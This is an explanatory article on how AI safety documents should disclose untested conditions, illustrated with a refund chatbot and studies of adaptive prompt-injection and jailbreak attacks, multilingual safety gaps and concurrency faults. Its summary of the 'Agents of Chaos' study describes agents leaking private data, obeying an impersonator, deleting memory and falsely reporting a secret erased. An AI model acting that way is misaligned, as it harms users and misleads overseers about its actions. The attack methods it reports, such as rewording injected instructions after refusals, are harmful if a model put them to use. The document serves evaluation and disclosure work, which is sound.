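# Disclosing Untested Behaviours in AI Safety Documentation

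## What does it mean to disclose that a behaviour was not tested?

When a company releases an AI system, it usually publishes a document describing how the system did in tests. Most people who have to make decisions about the system did not run those tests, so they depend on the document. A *safety document* is any document that reports the safety of an AI system to people who did not test it. Its *reviewers* are the people who must use it to make decisions, such as regulators, auditors, buyers and outside researchers.

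Every test takes place under particular conditions. For example, a team may test a chatbot with one user at a time, writing politely in English, during one week in March. An *untested behaviour* is how the chatbot acts under a condition nobody tried. Disclosing it means naming the condition and stating that nobody tested it, as in "We did not test the chatbot in Spanish." This disclosure doesn't imply that the chatbot does well or badly in Spanish.

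More testing shrinks the gap but cannot close it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all. A chatbot open to the public works in such a setting. Besides other languages, a test plan can miss *hostile input*, which is written to make the system misbehave, whether a user sends it or someone hides it in material the system reads. It can also miss *concurrency*, where several requests, users or agents act on the same data at the same time, and heavy *load*, where the system handles a large amount of work at once relative to its capacity. Another possible omission is *model drift*, a change over time in the system's behaviour or accuracy because the model, its surroundings or its inputs have changed.

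### The documents and their readers

The shortest safety document is the *model card*, in which a developer describes a model (the trained program that turns an input into an output) and publishes its test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format as a record of one or two pages. A *system card* covers the whole deployed product, including the model, chat window, filters, tools and rules of use. Test results for a model may not hold for the product built on it, and a developer may document only one of the two. Google published a model card for its language model PaLM 2 but, according to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a policy page from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, it had released no such document for Bard, the chat service that ran on PaLM 2.

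An *evaluation report*, written by the developer or an outside evaluator, describes a set of tests in detail. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, recommends that a detailed report include unresolved questions and any limits the company put on the evaluators' access. A reviewer needs both, and the access limits show which parts of the system the evaluators could not test.

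A *safety case* is a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and AI developers have taken it up since 2024. The developer typically writes the case, and the developer or a regulator then uses it to decide whether to release the system. The paper objects that AI safety cases tend to call a system safe because the developer found no problems with it at release. It points out that aircraft engineers base their confidence on design decisions made over years, with testing as one step among many. The objection matters for untested behaviours because a developer that tests few behaviours will also find few problems.

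Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to serve software developers choosing a model, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions who may want to seek a remedy. Few of these readers can rerun the tests.

### Four things that limitations sections mix together

Most safety documents have a passage on limitations that may contain several kinds of statement. For example, a shop might have a chatbot that can issue refunds.

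- In tests, the chatbot wrongly granted 2% of refund requests, mostly ones that arrived after the 30-day deadline. This is a *known limitation*, a weakness that testing or use has shown.
- The team wrote every test conversation in English, and some customers write in Spanish. How the chatbot handles their requests is an untested behaviour.
- The shop caps automatic refunds at $50 and has a clerk check a sample each day. It judges that some wrong refunds will still get through, and accepts the cost. This is a *residual risk*, the risk judged to remain after testing and safeguards.
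- Months later a delivery firm changes its tracking messages, and the chatbot starts to treat the phrase "return to sender" as an approved refund. Before that day it was a danger nobody had thought of.

The first two are easy to confuse because both sound like bad news, but the difference becomes clear when someone calculates with them. Suppose 30% of the shop's requests come in Spanish, with an unknown error rate *e*. The overall error rate is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × *e*. Since *e* could be anything from 0 to 100%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 31.4%. More testing in English would make the 2% figure more precise, but the range would still be 30 percentage points wide. An engineer may have good reasons to think *e* is close to 2%, but those reasons don't come from the shop's tests, and a reviewer would want to hear them.

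*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), an IBM Research proposal for documenting AI services, makes a similar distinction in statistical terms. It separates the average error a system makes on a given kind of data, which testers can estimate, from the unknown mismatch between the data the system learned from and the data it meets in use. It classes that mismatch as "epistemic uncertainty", or uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, and treats reducing it as part of safety.

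Residual risk is a judgement based on the other entries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts it with inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, and explains that safety engineers express risk in terms of a harm's severity and likelihood. Nobody has measured the likelihood of harm for the Spanish requests, so the shop's judgement rests partly on an assumption. The safeguards raise the same problem, because some safeguards for advanced AI have no sustained record in real use (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). If the shop writes only "residual risk: low", a reviewer cannot tell how much of that judgement came from measurement.

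A list of untested behaviours can include only conditions that someone imagined but did not try, so it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. A developer can, however, describe how it searched for dangers. Catalogues of known AI risks help with that search, but Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that such catalogues may give a misleading sense of completeness. A list of untested behaviours may do the same.

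### Six test statuses, and what a blank could mean

A document can report one of six *test statuses* for any condition. Suppose the refund chatbot's developer is writing about hostile instructions hidden in files that customers upload. The table gives an entry for each status and an ordinary reason a writer might leave it out.

| Test status | What the document could state | Why the entry might be missing |
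|---|---|---|
| Tested and passed | "We uploaded 300 files with hidden instructions. The chatbot obeyed none." | The writer thought a clean result was not worth the space. |
| Tested and failed | "The chatbot obeyed 12 of the 300 files and issued refunds." | A manager feared losing customers. |
| Partly tested | "We tried 300 text files and no images." | The team meant to report once it had finished. |
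| Not tested | "We have not tried files with hidden instructions." | The team ran out of time, or never considered the question. |
| Not applicable | "The chatbot accepts no files." | The writer saw nothing to report. |
| Tested, result withheld | "We tested this and are keeping the result private, because it could help attackers." | The security team cut the whole passage. |

If the documentation doesn't mention uploaded files, a reader cannot tell which of the six statuses applies, because any of them could be left out, including the best result and the worst.

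Professional reviewers run into this too. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. According to their account, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they still could not tell whether the case was meant to cover harm from simple mistakes, or from human misuse combined with scheming. They also could not tell whether the "AI model" in the argument included tools, long-term memory and guardrails. They found no published hazard analyses, which usually support a safety case, and could write only that they had no access to any that might exist. They therefore could not tell whether the hazard analyses were "not done" or "done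 and withheld", in the table's terms.

The reviewers called DeepMind's document unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model. They had little contact with the company, and a few more conversations might have settled some of these points, but most readers of a safety document never speak to the developer.

NTIA describes the same difficulty across the industry. Because developers choose what to put in their cards, the agency found it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 was clearer than a blank because it openly declined to give details of the model's size, data and training method, so readers knew that the information existed and that OpenAI was withholding it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further by proposing that outside evaluators explain whether a company's redactions affect their conclusions.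 A reviewer would then learn how much a withheld result matters without seeing it.

### Why "may produce errors" discloses nothing about testing

Many products carry a general warning such as "this assistant may produce errors". It is true of every AI system, and its author can write it without knowing anything about the tests. The shop could attach it to the refund chatbot whether the chatbot had passed the file test, failed it, or never been given it.

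Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why a warning that appears on every product carries no information about what the developer tried. A reader starts with some probability for each of the six statuses, and evidence shifts those probabilities only if it is more likely under one status than under another. Such a warning is equally likely under all six, so the reader's probabilities stay the same. The warning may still do some good, for instance by prompting a customer to check the refund amount.

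A statement about intended use can leave unclear whether the developer tested the uses it rules out. Mitchell and colleagues give "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" as a sample entry for uses outside a system's scope (a token is a word or piece of a word). This advice is useful and much more specific than a general disclaimer, but a reader cannot tell whether the developer tried short texts and saw the model fail, or never tried them.

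### Where the idea entered AI documentation

Older software testing standards already called for testers to record what they left out. In AI, the practice goes back to two proposals from 2018. IBM researchers posted a first version of FactSheets in August, and the model cards paper, mostly by Google researchers, followed in October.

Mitchell and colleagues argued partly from cases in which people left out of testing were later harmed. Crash-test dummies with typically female proportions came into use only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in real side impacts. Drugs tested only on men led to overdoses in women. In machine learning, Joy Buolamwini noticed that commercial face recognition products could not detect her face, and later showed with colleagues that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

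"Model Cards for Model Reporting" provides a template that ends with a section called "Caveats and Recommendations", which includes the prompt "Were there any relevant groups that were not represented in the evaluation dataset?" Developers who answer it disclose untested behaviours, but only those that concern groups of people. The section on factors is broader. There, developers are asked to list every foreseeable factor that might change performance, list the factors they actually evaluated, and explain any difference between the two lists. Readers can identify the untested conditions by finding the factors that appear only on the first list.

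The paper's first sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, lists eight relevant factors: gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. Subtracting the two evaluated factors, gender and age, leaves six that were not tested. The card's stated reason is that no public set of smiling photographs came with labels for those six. Its caveats repeat that the test data did not capture race or skin type, and add that others had reported errors linked to these. The second sample card, for a program that scores toxic comments, is weaker on this point because its caveats say that the test comments were few and specific and the test "not comprehensive", but do not name any untested condition.

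Arnold and colleagues proposed a broader disclosure, the FactSheet, modelled on the declarations of conformity that manufacturers write about their own products. They said it would cover how a service "may respond to untested scenarios", but the questionnaire in their appendix does not fully cover this. The closest question, "What is the expected performance on unseen data or data with different distributions?", asks for a forecast. In machine learning, "unseen" data also means data the model did not learn from. Any proper test uses such data, so a supplier could answer the first half of the question entirely from conditions it had tested. Other questions ask how the supplier tests for drift over time and whether it checked the service against attacks, but none directly asks which conditions went untested.

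The form also lets suppliers answer "N/A" or "Proprietary", or skip a question that does not apply. In the sample answers, written for an invented fingerprint service, the supplier names two kinds of attack it tested and reports that the service passed. Asked whether any third party had tested the service, it answers "No", which is a plain and useful disclosure. It predicts "extremely poor performance" on other types of fingerprint sensor but describes no test, so a reader cannot tell a measured failure from an educated guess. Its whole answer on testing for drift is "Proprietary", which does not reveal whether it ran a test. The proposal lets suppliers add results to a FactSheet but not remove them, which discourages convenient omissions.

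Neither proposal could force a developer to be candid. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of the people who create it, and doubted that standard formats could soon prevent misleading cards. Their template and IBM's questionnaire leave three questions open. The first is which untested behaviours a developer should list, since it cannot list them all. The second is how to state them so that a reviewer can distinguish a behaviour that was not tested from a failed test or withheld information. The third is how leaving a behaviour out affects trust, specifically whether reviewers notice the omission and whether they end up with *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system or the document is.

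## What stays unknown when only cooperative users writing in English were tested?

The refund chatbot's 2% error rate came from tests written in English. If the testers also all played honest customers, the figure doesn't measure how often the chatbot errs when a customer tries to trick it or writes in Spanish. Researchers have measured both conditions in other AI systems, and the results often differ so much from those for cooperative users writing in English that a reader cannot assume the same figure applies.

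### Direct and indirect attacks

Hostile input is a *direct attack* when the user sends it, and an *indirect attack* when someone else puts it in material the system reads, such as an email or a web page, without the user's knowledge. *Prompt injection* is text, sent by either route, meant to override the instructions a system should follow. A *jailbreak* is a direct attack meant to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse.

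Indirect attacks matter most for *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email, a web browser or a payment account. Ma, Li and colleagues point out in *AutoDojo* (2026) that many of an agent's actions are hard to undo, so a single hijacked step can cause real harm.

A good result on one route of attack, direct or indirect, does not carry over to the other. In August 2026 OpenAI added prompt injection results to the system card for its model GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, a rate roughly 75 times as high. The two tests used different attacks, so part of the gap may come from harder attacks rather than the route. Still, a buyer whose agent reads incoming email would learn little from the direct figure alone.

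### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

In many tests of hostile input, the tester runs a fixed list of attack texts against the new system, often ones that worked on earlier systems, and reports the share that succeeded. An adaptive attacker instead watches how the system responds, revises the attack and tries again.

Ma and colleagues automated the adaptive approach. Their program starts from known attacks and ranks them by how often each succeeded against a defended agent. A language model uses the ranking to suggest why the weaker attacks failed and writes a new one, which the program tests and adds to the ranking. The program's only feedback is whether an attack worked, which is about as much as an outside attacker could observe. One of the ten defences they tested, a filter called PIGuard, blocked every attack on the fixed list when it protected an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but the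 adaptive program got past it 28.0% of the time.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The gap also appears in models without an added defence. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attacks on three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. Franco also tried fixed templates on two of the models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. These templates disguise a request but do not react to the reply, and they almost never worked. A search program that revised its wording did much better. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that the answer was harmful.

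| System under attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on GPT-4o-mini with the PIGuard filter | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| Agents with either of two defences that rearrange the prompt | as low as 1% | above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.17% | 8.52% | Franco |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.04% | 5.02% | Franco |

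The rows can't be compared with each other because the researchers used different goals and counted attempts differently. Within every row, though, the system looks far better on the fixed list. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap: adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against the defences that did best on fixed lists. To limit costs, that comparison used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so 50.0% probably overstates the average.

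This is partly because a defence can work only on the attacks in the list. A filter may detect the phrasing of well-known attacks, and so block every one of them but miss a reworded version.

Testing a fixed list of attacks gives their average success rate, but an attacker needs only one success. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1%, an attacker who tried 200 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

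Real attempts are not independent, so nobody can calculate the success rate over many attempts from the rate for a single one. VentureBeat reported results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic tested on a computer with a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, it would have passed 98% after only 20. Evidently some scenarios failed early while others held throughout, and a reader needs both numbers to see this. With safeguards on, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so its results also depend heavily on the environment.

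A defence can still do well under adaptive testing. In Ma and colleagues' tests on the GPT-4o-mini agent, five defences scored nearly the same on the fixed list of attacks, keeping the attacks' success rate near zero. Under the adaptive program, four of them weakened, but Progent stayed effective. Progent limits which actions the agent may take, so it can stop an attack without recognising it.

A failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence of robustness if the attacker had no way to improve. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist indirect attacks, claims success against fixed attacks. It also describes runs with an adaptive attack program, which could not improve because it received no signal to tell better attempts from worse ones. The paper leaves those runs out of its results, explains why, and states: "Robustness to model-adaptive prompt injection remains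 an open question." Of the six test statuses, this is "partly tested", and readers can see that the adaptive part is missing.

### Who attacked, how hard, and with what access

"We tested against adaptive attackers" is still too vague, because some attackers succeed far more often than others. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained against other models. In one set of test scenarios targeting GPT-5.1, human attackers succeeded in 13% and the automated attacker in 84%. A document that reported only the human result would have made GPT-5.1 look fairly robust.

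Automated attackers are not always stronger than human ones. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario, and they consider skilled people better than most automated methods. The contests involved different systems and different people. A developer therefore has to say who the attackers were, because describing them only as "human" or "automated" doesn't show how strong they were.

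It also matters whether the model was trained against the attacker used to test it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and also used GPT-Red to measure the model's 0.05% failure rate on direct attacks. OpenAI ran the test in environments it had held out of training, so the result isn't mere memorisation, but an attacker not used in training might succeed more often.

The amount of effort put into testing is easier to report. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI states that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across many requests. A reviewer can use this figure to distinguish the searches from a brief test, but not to judge how clever they were. Nasr and colleagues set a demanding standard, arguing that a defence is not truly secure if someone can overcome it by running a cluster of ordinary GPUs for a day.

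Attackers also differ in what they can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- The attacker has the complete model, including its internal calculations.
- The attacker can send inputs and see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.
- The attacker can send inputs and see only the finished output.

A developer who tests at the last level of access is testing a chatbot behind a web page. If the developer then publishes the model for anyone to download, every attacker has the first level of access, which the test did not cover.

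Franco's report handles a gap in its testing well. The newest of the three models, Fable 5.1, was tested against only two of the four kinds of attack. Franco abandoned one of the others because of its cost and never started the last. The results table marks both as "n/r", for "not run", with a note that this differs from a measured zero. Since fixed templates had scored 0.17% and 0.04% on the older models, many readers would otherwise have taken a blank for another near-zero result.

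### Two weeks of open-ended attacks on live agents

The tests described so far used attack goals chosen in advance. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let people improvise. In February 2026 they set up a small group of agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, messaging and other tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine, which ran around the clock, and could use email, the chat service Discord, stored files and system commands. Two of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the others on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes trying to break them.

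Several failures came from requests that looked harmless. One agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in an email, but when the same person asked for the whole email, the agent sent it with the number, a bank account and medical details intact. Another agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine of them. A tester who relied on the agent's own report would have recorded another failure as a success. An agent that had promised to keep a secret disabled its own email program and reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox.

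Persistence changed the results, as it does in automated tests. Several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed. Then one tried from a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier suspicious behaviour. The agent accepted the false identity, deleted its own memory files and gave the impostor administrative control. If the researchers had stopped after the first few attempts, they could have written "tested and passed". In another case, a researcher planted instructions in an outside document that an agent consulted. The agent refused about half the time. The researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal, sometimes guided by the agent's stated reasons, and the agent eventually complied in every case.

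The agents also refused to forge an email's sender, alter stored messages, or follow instructions hidden in an image. Shapira and colleagues report these refusals alongside the failures and warn that "a failed attempt doesn't mean it can't happen", citing the impersonation as an example.

The study has considerable limits. It describes eleven main case studies, but not all were successful attacks. In one, two agents helped each other download research papers, and in another, a model provider cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects. One of the eleven took place after the two weeks had ended. The researchers did not try to estimate failure rates or record every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate how often an agent would give in. They also let several people use the agents, against OpenClaw's security advice, and gave the agents unrestricted access to system commands.

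The study shows that these failures can happen, since one example is enough for that. It is weaker evidence of how common they are, because a developer could fairly object that a sensible customer would never run agents this way. The study is also a good source of conditions for a developer's own list. For example, tests in which the only user is the owner cannot show what an agent does when a stranger writes to it, or when someone claims to be the owner.

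### The same harmful requests in six languages

Most AI safety testing is done in English, much as most ordinary product testing is done with cooperative users. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) ran a small experiment on what English-only testing misses. Gaikwad machine-translated 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, answered in each language, and another model labelled every answer safe or unsafe. Gaikwad then dropped the 25 requests about copyrighted text, which turned out to measure the model's ability rather than its safety, and reported results for the other 75.

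In English, 0 of 75 answers were unsafe. Across the other five languages, 35 of 375 (9.3%) were unsafe, with five to eight in each. Of those 35, 24 came from the 25 requests that include a passage of background text.

Gaikwad reports a probability of 0.0013 that a gap this large would arise by chance if the true rates were equal. That calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, although they are answers to five translations of the same 75 requests. Comparing each language with English separately avoids this problem. In Tagalog, which had the fewest failures, five requests drew an unsafe answer in Tagalog and a safe one in English, and none did the reverse. If language made no difference, each of the five unsafe answers would be equally likely to occur in either language, and the probability that all five would be in Tagalog is 1/2⁵, or about 3%. For Swahili and Bengali, with eight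 failures each, the probability is 1/2⁸, or 0.4%. The difference looks real for this model and this grader, although its size is uncertain.

The main worry is the grader, a very small model that may be worse at judging Yoruba than English. Gaikwad notes that the 24% rate for Yoruba requests with background text rests on six answers that no Yoruba speaker has checked. The experiment also cannot separate grading errors from translation errors, limited training data in a language, or cultural differences in how people phrase a request. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof and expects that prompts adapted to local use would expose more failures. That may be right, but if the grader is unreliable, the true rate could be higher or lower than the measured one.

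Gaikwad's larger argument is about harms that are missing from the test set. A benchmark fixes in advance which harms to look for. Better attackers search that list more thoroughly, but they cannot learn from that search that a harm is missing from the list. Gaikwad compares this with cryptography in the early 1990s, when academic researchers had concentrated on the mathematics of bank security. Ross Anderson then surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedures.

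Gaikwad grants that it helps when developers repair such gaps after release, as reports of harm come in. He points out that Llama's failure rate is far below the 79% that other researchers measured on GPT-4 in 2023 with translated attacks. But the main databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so reports of harm to Yoruba speakers may never reach the developers who would fix the problem.

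The experiment doesn't test the argument about missing harms, because it translated an English list and so could not reveal harms the list had left out. It shows that harms already on the list get through more often in other languages. That argument rests on the historical cases and on other research that Gaikwad cites, such as UbuntuGuard, a test set that draws on questions from 155 African specialists. Its creators found that English-centred tests overstate how safe models are in other languages. Either way, it follows, as Gaikwad proposes, that anyone who publishes a benchmark should state which languages, legal systems and settings it does not represent.

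### English is not always the safer language

The evidence does not support treating an English result as an upper limit on a model's safety in other languages. *International joint testing exercise*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test by government bodies from several countries. Two models acted as agents on tasks that could leak sensitive information or assist fraud, in nine languages including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Overall, English was only marginally safer than the rest, with a pass rate of about 40%. For some models and types of task there was no appreciable difference, and for others the English results were worse.

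This test had better human checking than Gaikwad's, since people in the participating countries reviewed results in their own languages. The reviewers disagreed with the two automatic graders on about 23% and 28% of cases, and for most languages the automatic graders were too lenient. The prompts were still mostly translations, the agents had few guardrails, and the testers warned that the dataset was small. Because the English baseline was only 40%, finding that an agent was as safe in another language as in English would not show that it was safe.

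*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate phones and found a case in which switching to English made things worse. The researchers collected moments from real phone use at which the next tap matters, such as a payment screen. They showed models the user's instruction, the recent history and the current screen, and recorded the action each model chose. In one experiment on about 200 of these moments, they translated the instruction from Chinese into English and left the screen in Chinese.

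| Model | Unsafe actions, Chinese instruction | Unsafe actions, English instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 17.5% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 14.5% | 20.5% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 25.5% | 20.0% |

Unsafe actions rose in four of the five models, and roughly doubled or more in three. This shows that a model can become less safe when the instruction switches to English, even though most safety tests are in English. It does not show that English is riskier than Chinese in general, because the English condition mixed two languages and Tang and colleagues did not test phones with English screens. Many people mix languages on their phones in this way, with apps in one language and a personal assistant in another.

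In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models harmful requests, each with a link to a web page containing relevant material. A model could decline to open the page, or open it and then refuse to help. The researchers varied the language of the request, the page and the answer separately to distinguish their effects.

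The models opened the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and an average of 67.4% across six other languages, and the rate rose in all ten models. Harmless requests were also sent to check whether models open pages more readily for everyone when they are less sure of the language. In the four commercial models, the rate for harmless requests stayed near 95% in both English and Igbo, while the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% to 73.3%, so these models were worse at telling the two apart in Igbo.

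Translating only the page did not consistently increase harmful answers. Requiring an answer in the page's language raised harmful answers in the commercial models from 50.3% to 57.4% of matched cases, mainly in Chinese and Hindi. Translating only the system's standing instructions and tool descriptions, which users never see, led the commercial models to open the page for 5.8 to 12.1 percentage points more of the harmful requests.

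These prompts were also machine translations. Automatic checks indicated that most kept their meaning, but the researchers could not find native speakers to confirm this, and the size of the effect changed with the translator. The direction of the effect stayed the same when they kept only the translations that passed the strictest checks. Together, the studies suggest that moving away from English often weakens safeguards, and that the amount varies with the model, the task and the part of the system that changes language. A developer cannot estimate that amount from English results.

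### When failure to understand looks like safety

In Tang and colleagues' table, Kimi seems safer with English instructions because it more often did nothing useful, such as tapping on an irrelevant part of the screen. Its share of safe actions fell from 33.0% to 29.0%.

Many safety tests would miss this, because they count only whether harm occurred. Tang and colleagues sort each action into one of three groups: safe, unsafe, or of no use either way. The three shares add up to 100%, so

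share without harm = safe share + useless share.

The formula explains an odd result from the main test. Claude Opus 4.6 caused no harm at 92.1% of the risky moments, and AutoGLM, a much weaker model, caused none at 90.5%. But Claude took the safe action 57.9% of the time and AutoGLM only 19.0%. AutoGLM mostly avoided harm by failing to do anything relevant. The researchers produced the same effect by removing the screenshots, so that models couldn't see the screen. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

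Language can have the same effect as removing the screenshots. Nawal and colleagues asked the four smallest models in their study to state the goal of each harmful request. They could do this for 99.2% of English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. In those four languages, harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 52.7%, but refusals stayed near 25%, and the estimated share of answers that misunderstood the task or made no sense rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. The fall in harmful answers could therefore be mistaken for an improvement. An automatic grader sorted the answers and no person checked its categories, so the exact shares are uncertain.

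The copyright requests that Gaikwad dropped are a simple case of the same problem. Llama reproduced English song lyrics on request but not Yoruba ones, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics.

This kind of safety can be lost even if nobody weakens the model's safeguards, because a later version that understands Yoruba better may start to comply with the requests that confused its predecessor. A document that listed Yoruba as "tested and passed" would not have disclosed this risk.

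A model can also score well on hostile-input tests by answering fewer prompts. As OpenAI puts it, "a model that does less is naturally harder to attack". In Franco's tests, Fable 5 appeared clearly more resistant to adaptive search than Opus 4.8, but it also answered far fewer of the hostile prompts, 56.1% against 91.0%. Among the prompts each model answered, the search succeeded at nearly the same rate, 9.7% against 10.1%. Not answering is often the right response to a hostile prompt, so this is a less serious problem than confusion. But a reviewer should know whether a good score came from not answering or from confusion, and whether the model also fails to answer honest users. Running a set of harmless requests in the same language and setting would show both.

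### What an entry has to specify

An entry that reads "tested for prompt injection and in multiple languages" is compatible with nearly every result above, good or bad. The table shows the details that would let a reviewer interpret such an entry, using invented examples for the refund chatbot.

| Detail | Entry for the refund chatbot |
|---|---|
| Route of attack | We attacked through customers' chat messages. We did not test instructions hidden in uploaded files or in the delivery firm's tracking messages. |
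| Type of attacker | Two members of our staff and one automated program took part. All of them revised their attempts after seeing the replies. |
| Effort | They made up to 50 attempts at each of 30 goals, and we report success at the first attempt and by the 50th. |
| Access | They used the same chat window as customers and could not see the model's internal calculations. |
| Earlier exposure | We had not trained the chatbot on attacks from this program. |
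| Languages by name | We tested English and Spanish, and no others. |
| Language of each part | Customers' messages were in Spanish. The chatbot's instructions and the refund policy stayed in English. |
| Origin of the prompts | Spanish speakers in Mexico wrote 200 prompts. A program translated another 300 from English, and nobody checked them. |
| Grading | A Spanish-speaking clerk read every answer and counted correct refusals separately from answers that missed the point. |

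The disclosure should state on its own line where the prompts came from, because translation removes much of what makes real messages hard to judge. Gaikwad lists slang, local euphemisms, religious and political references, and mixing two languages in one sentence. A test on prompts translated from English into Spanish covers what English speakers would ask but may miss what Spanish-speaking customers ask. Slang and references also vary by country, so the disclosure may need to say which country's Spanish was tested.

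A reviewer should also check whether the developer tested the conditions together. The shop might report that its chatbot resists hostile customers who write in English and serves honest customers well in Spanish. Neither result covers a hostile customer who writes in Spanish, and the studies by Gaikwad and by Nawal and colleagues give reason to expect problems in that case. If the shop hasn't tested this combination, it should list it separately as "not tested".

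## What stays unknown when a system was tested one request at a time?

Suppose the shop's testers waited for the refund chatbot to reply to each message before sending the next. Their results would not cover concurrency or load, which are separate conditions. Two messages about the same order can collide even when the system is almost idle. A thousand customers asking about different orders can overload the system without any two of them touching the same record. A developer that reports only "tested with 1,000 users" may have tested load but not collisions.

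### One user's data on another user's screen

In March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI traced the fault to the software that linked its server to a cache, a fast temporary store of user information. The server kept a pool of connections to the cache and reused them for different users. The leak happened in four steps:

1. A request for one user's data went out on a shared connection.
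2. The request ended early, before the server had collected the reply.
3. The reply stayed on the connection, which went back into the pool.
4. The next request on that connection, for a different user, picked up the leftover reply.

Usually the leftover data was the wrong type, and the second user got an error message. When the type matched, the second user saw the first user's data and nothing looked wrong.

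The leak became serious when a change to the server caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached someone else.

A tester working alone could not have found this fault, because any leftover reply would have been the tester's own. Simulating many users might not have exposed it either, because it occurred only if requests were also cancelled. The incident is evidence about privacy but not about refusals, since the language model played no part in it.

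### Two agents refund one order

A refund agent checks the order and then pays. If the order changes between those steps, the agent acts on outdated information. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* fault, or a check-then-act fault. Suppose a customer asks for a $40 refund by chat and again by email, and a different agent handles each message.

| Time | Agent A (chat) | Agent B (email) | Order record |
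|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Reads the record | | Not refunded |
| 1 second | | Reads the record | Not refunded |
| 2 seconds | Pays $40 and updates the record | | Refunded |
| 3 seconds | | Pays $40 and updates the record | Refunded |

The shop has paid $80 for a $40 order, and the record shows an ordinary refund. Both agents followed the refund policy, and each would pass if tested alone.

The usual remedy is to make the check part of the write. Each agent sends the database a single command, "mark this order refunded if nobody has refunded it yet", and pays the refund only if the command succeeds. The database runs one command before the other, so the second fails and only the first agent pays.

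Language models make the fault more likely by lengthening the time between a check and the action that depends on it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured an average gap of 1.70 seconds between two dependent steps in a simulated office chat. When they combined the steps so that the model didn't have to interpret the first result, the gap fell to 0.07 seconds. *CoAgent* (2026) describes another cause. A value that an agent has read stays in its working text, and the agent treats it as current at every later step, even if someone has changed it.

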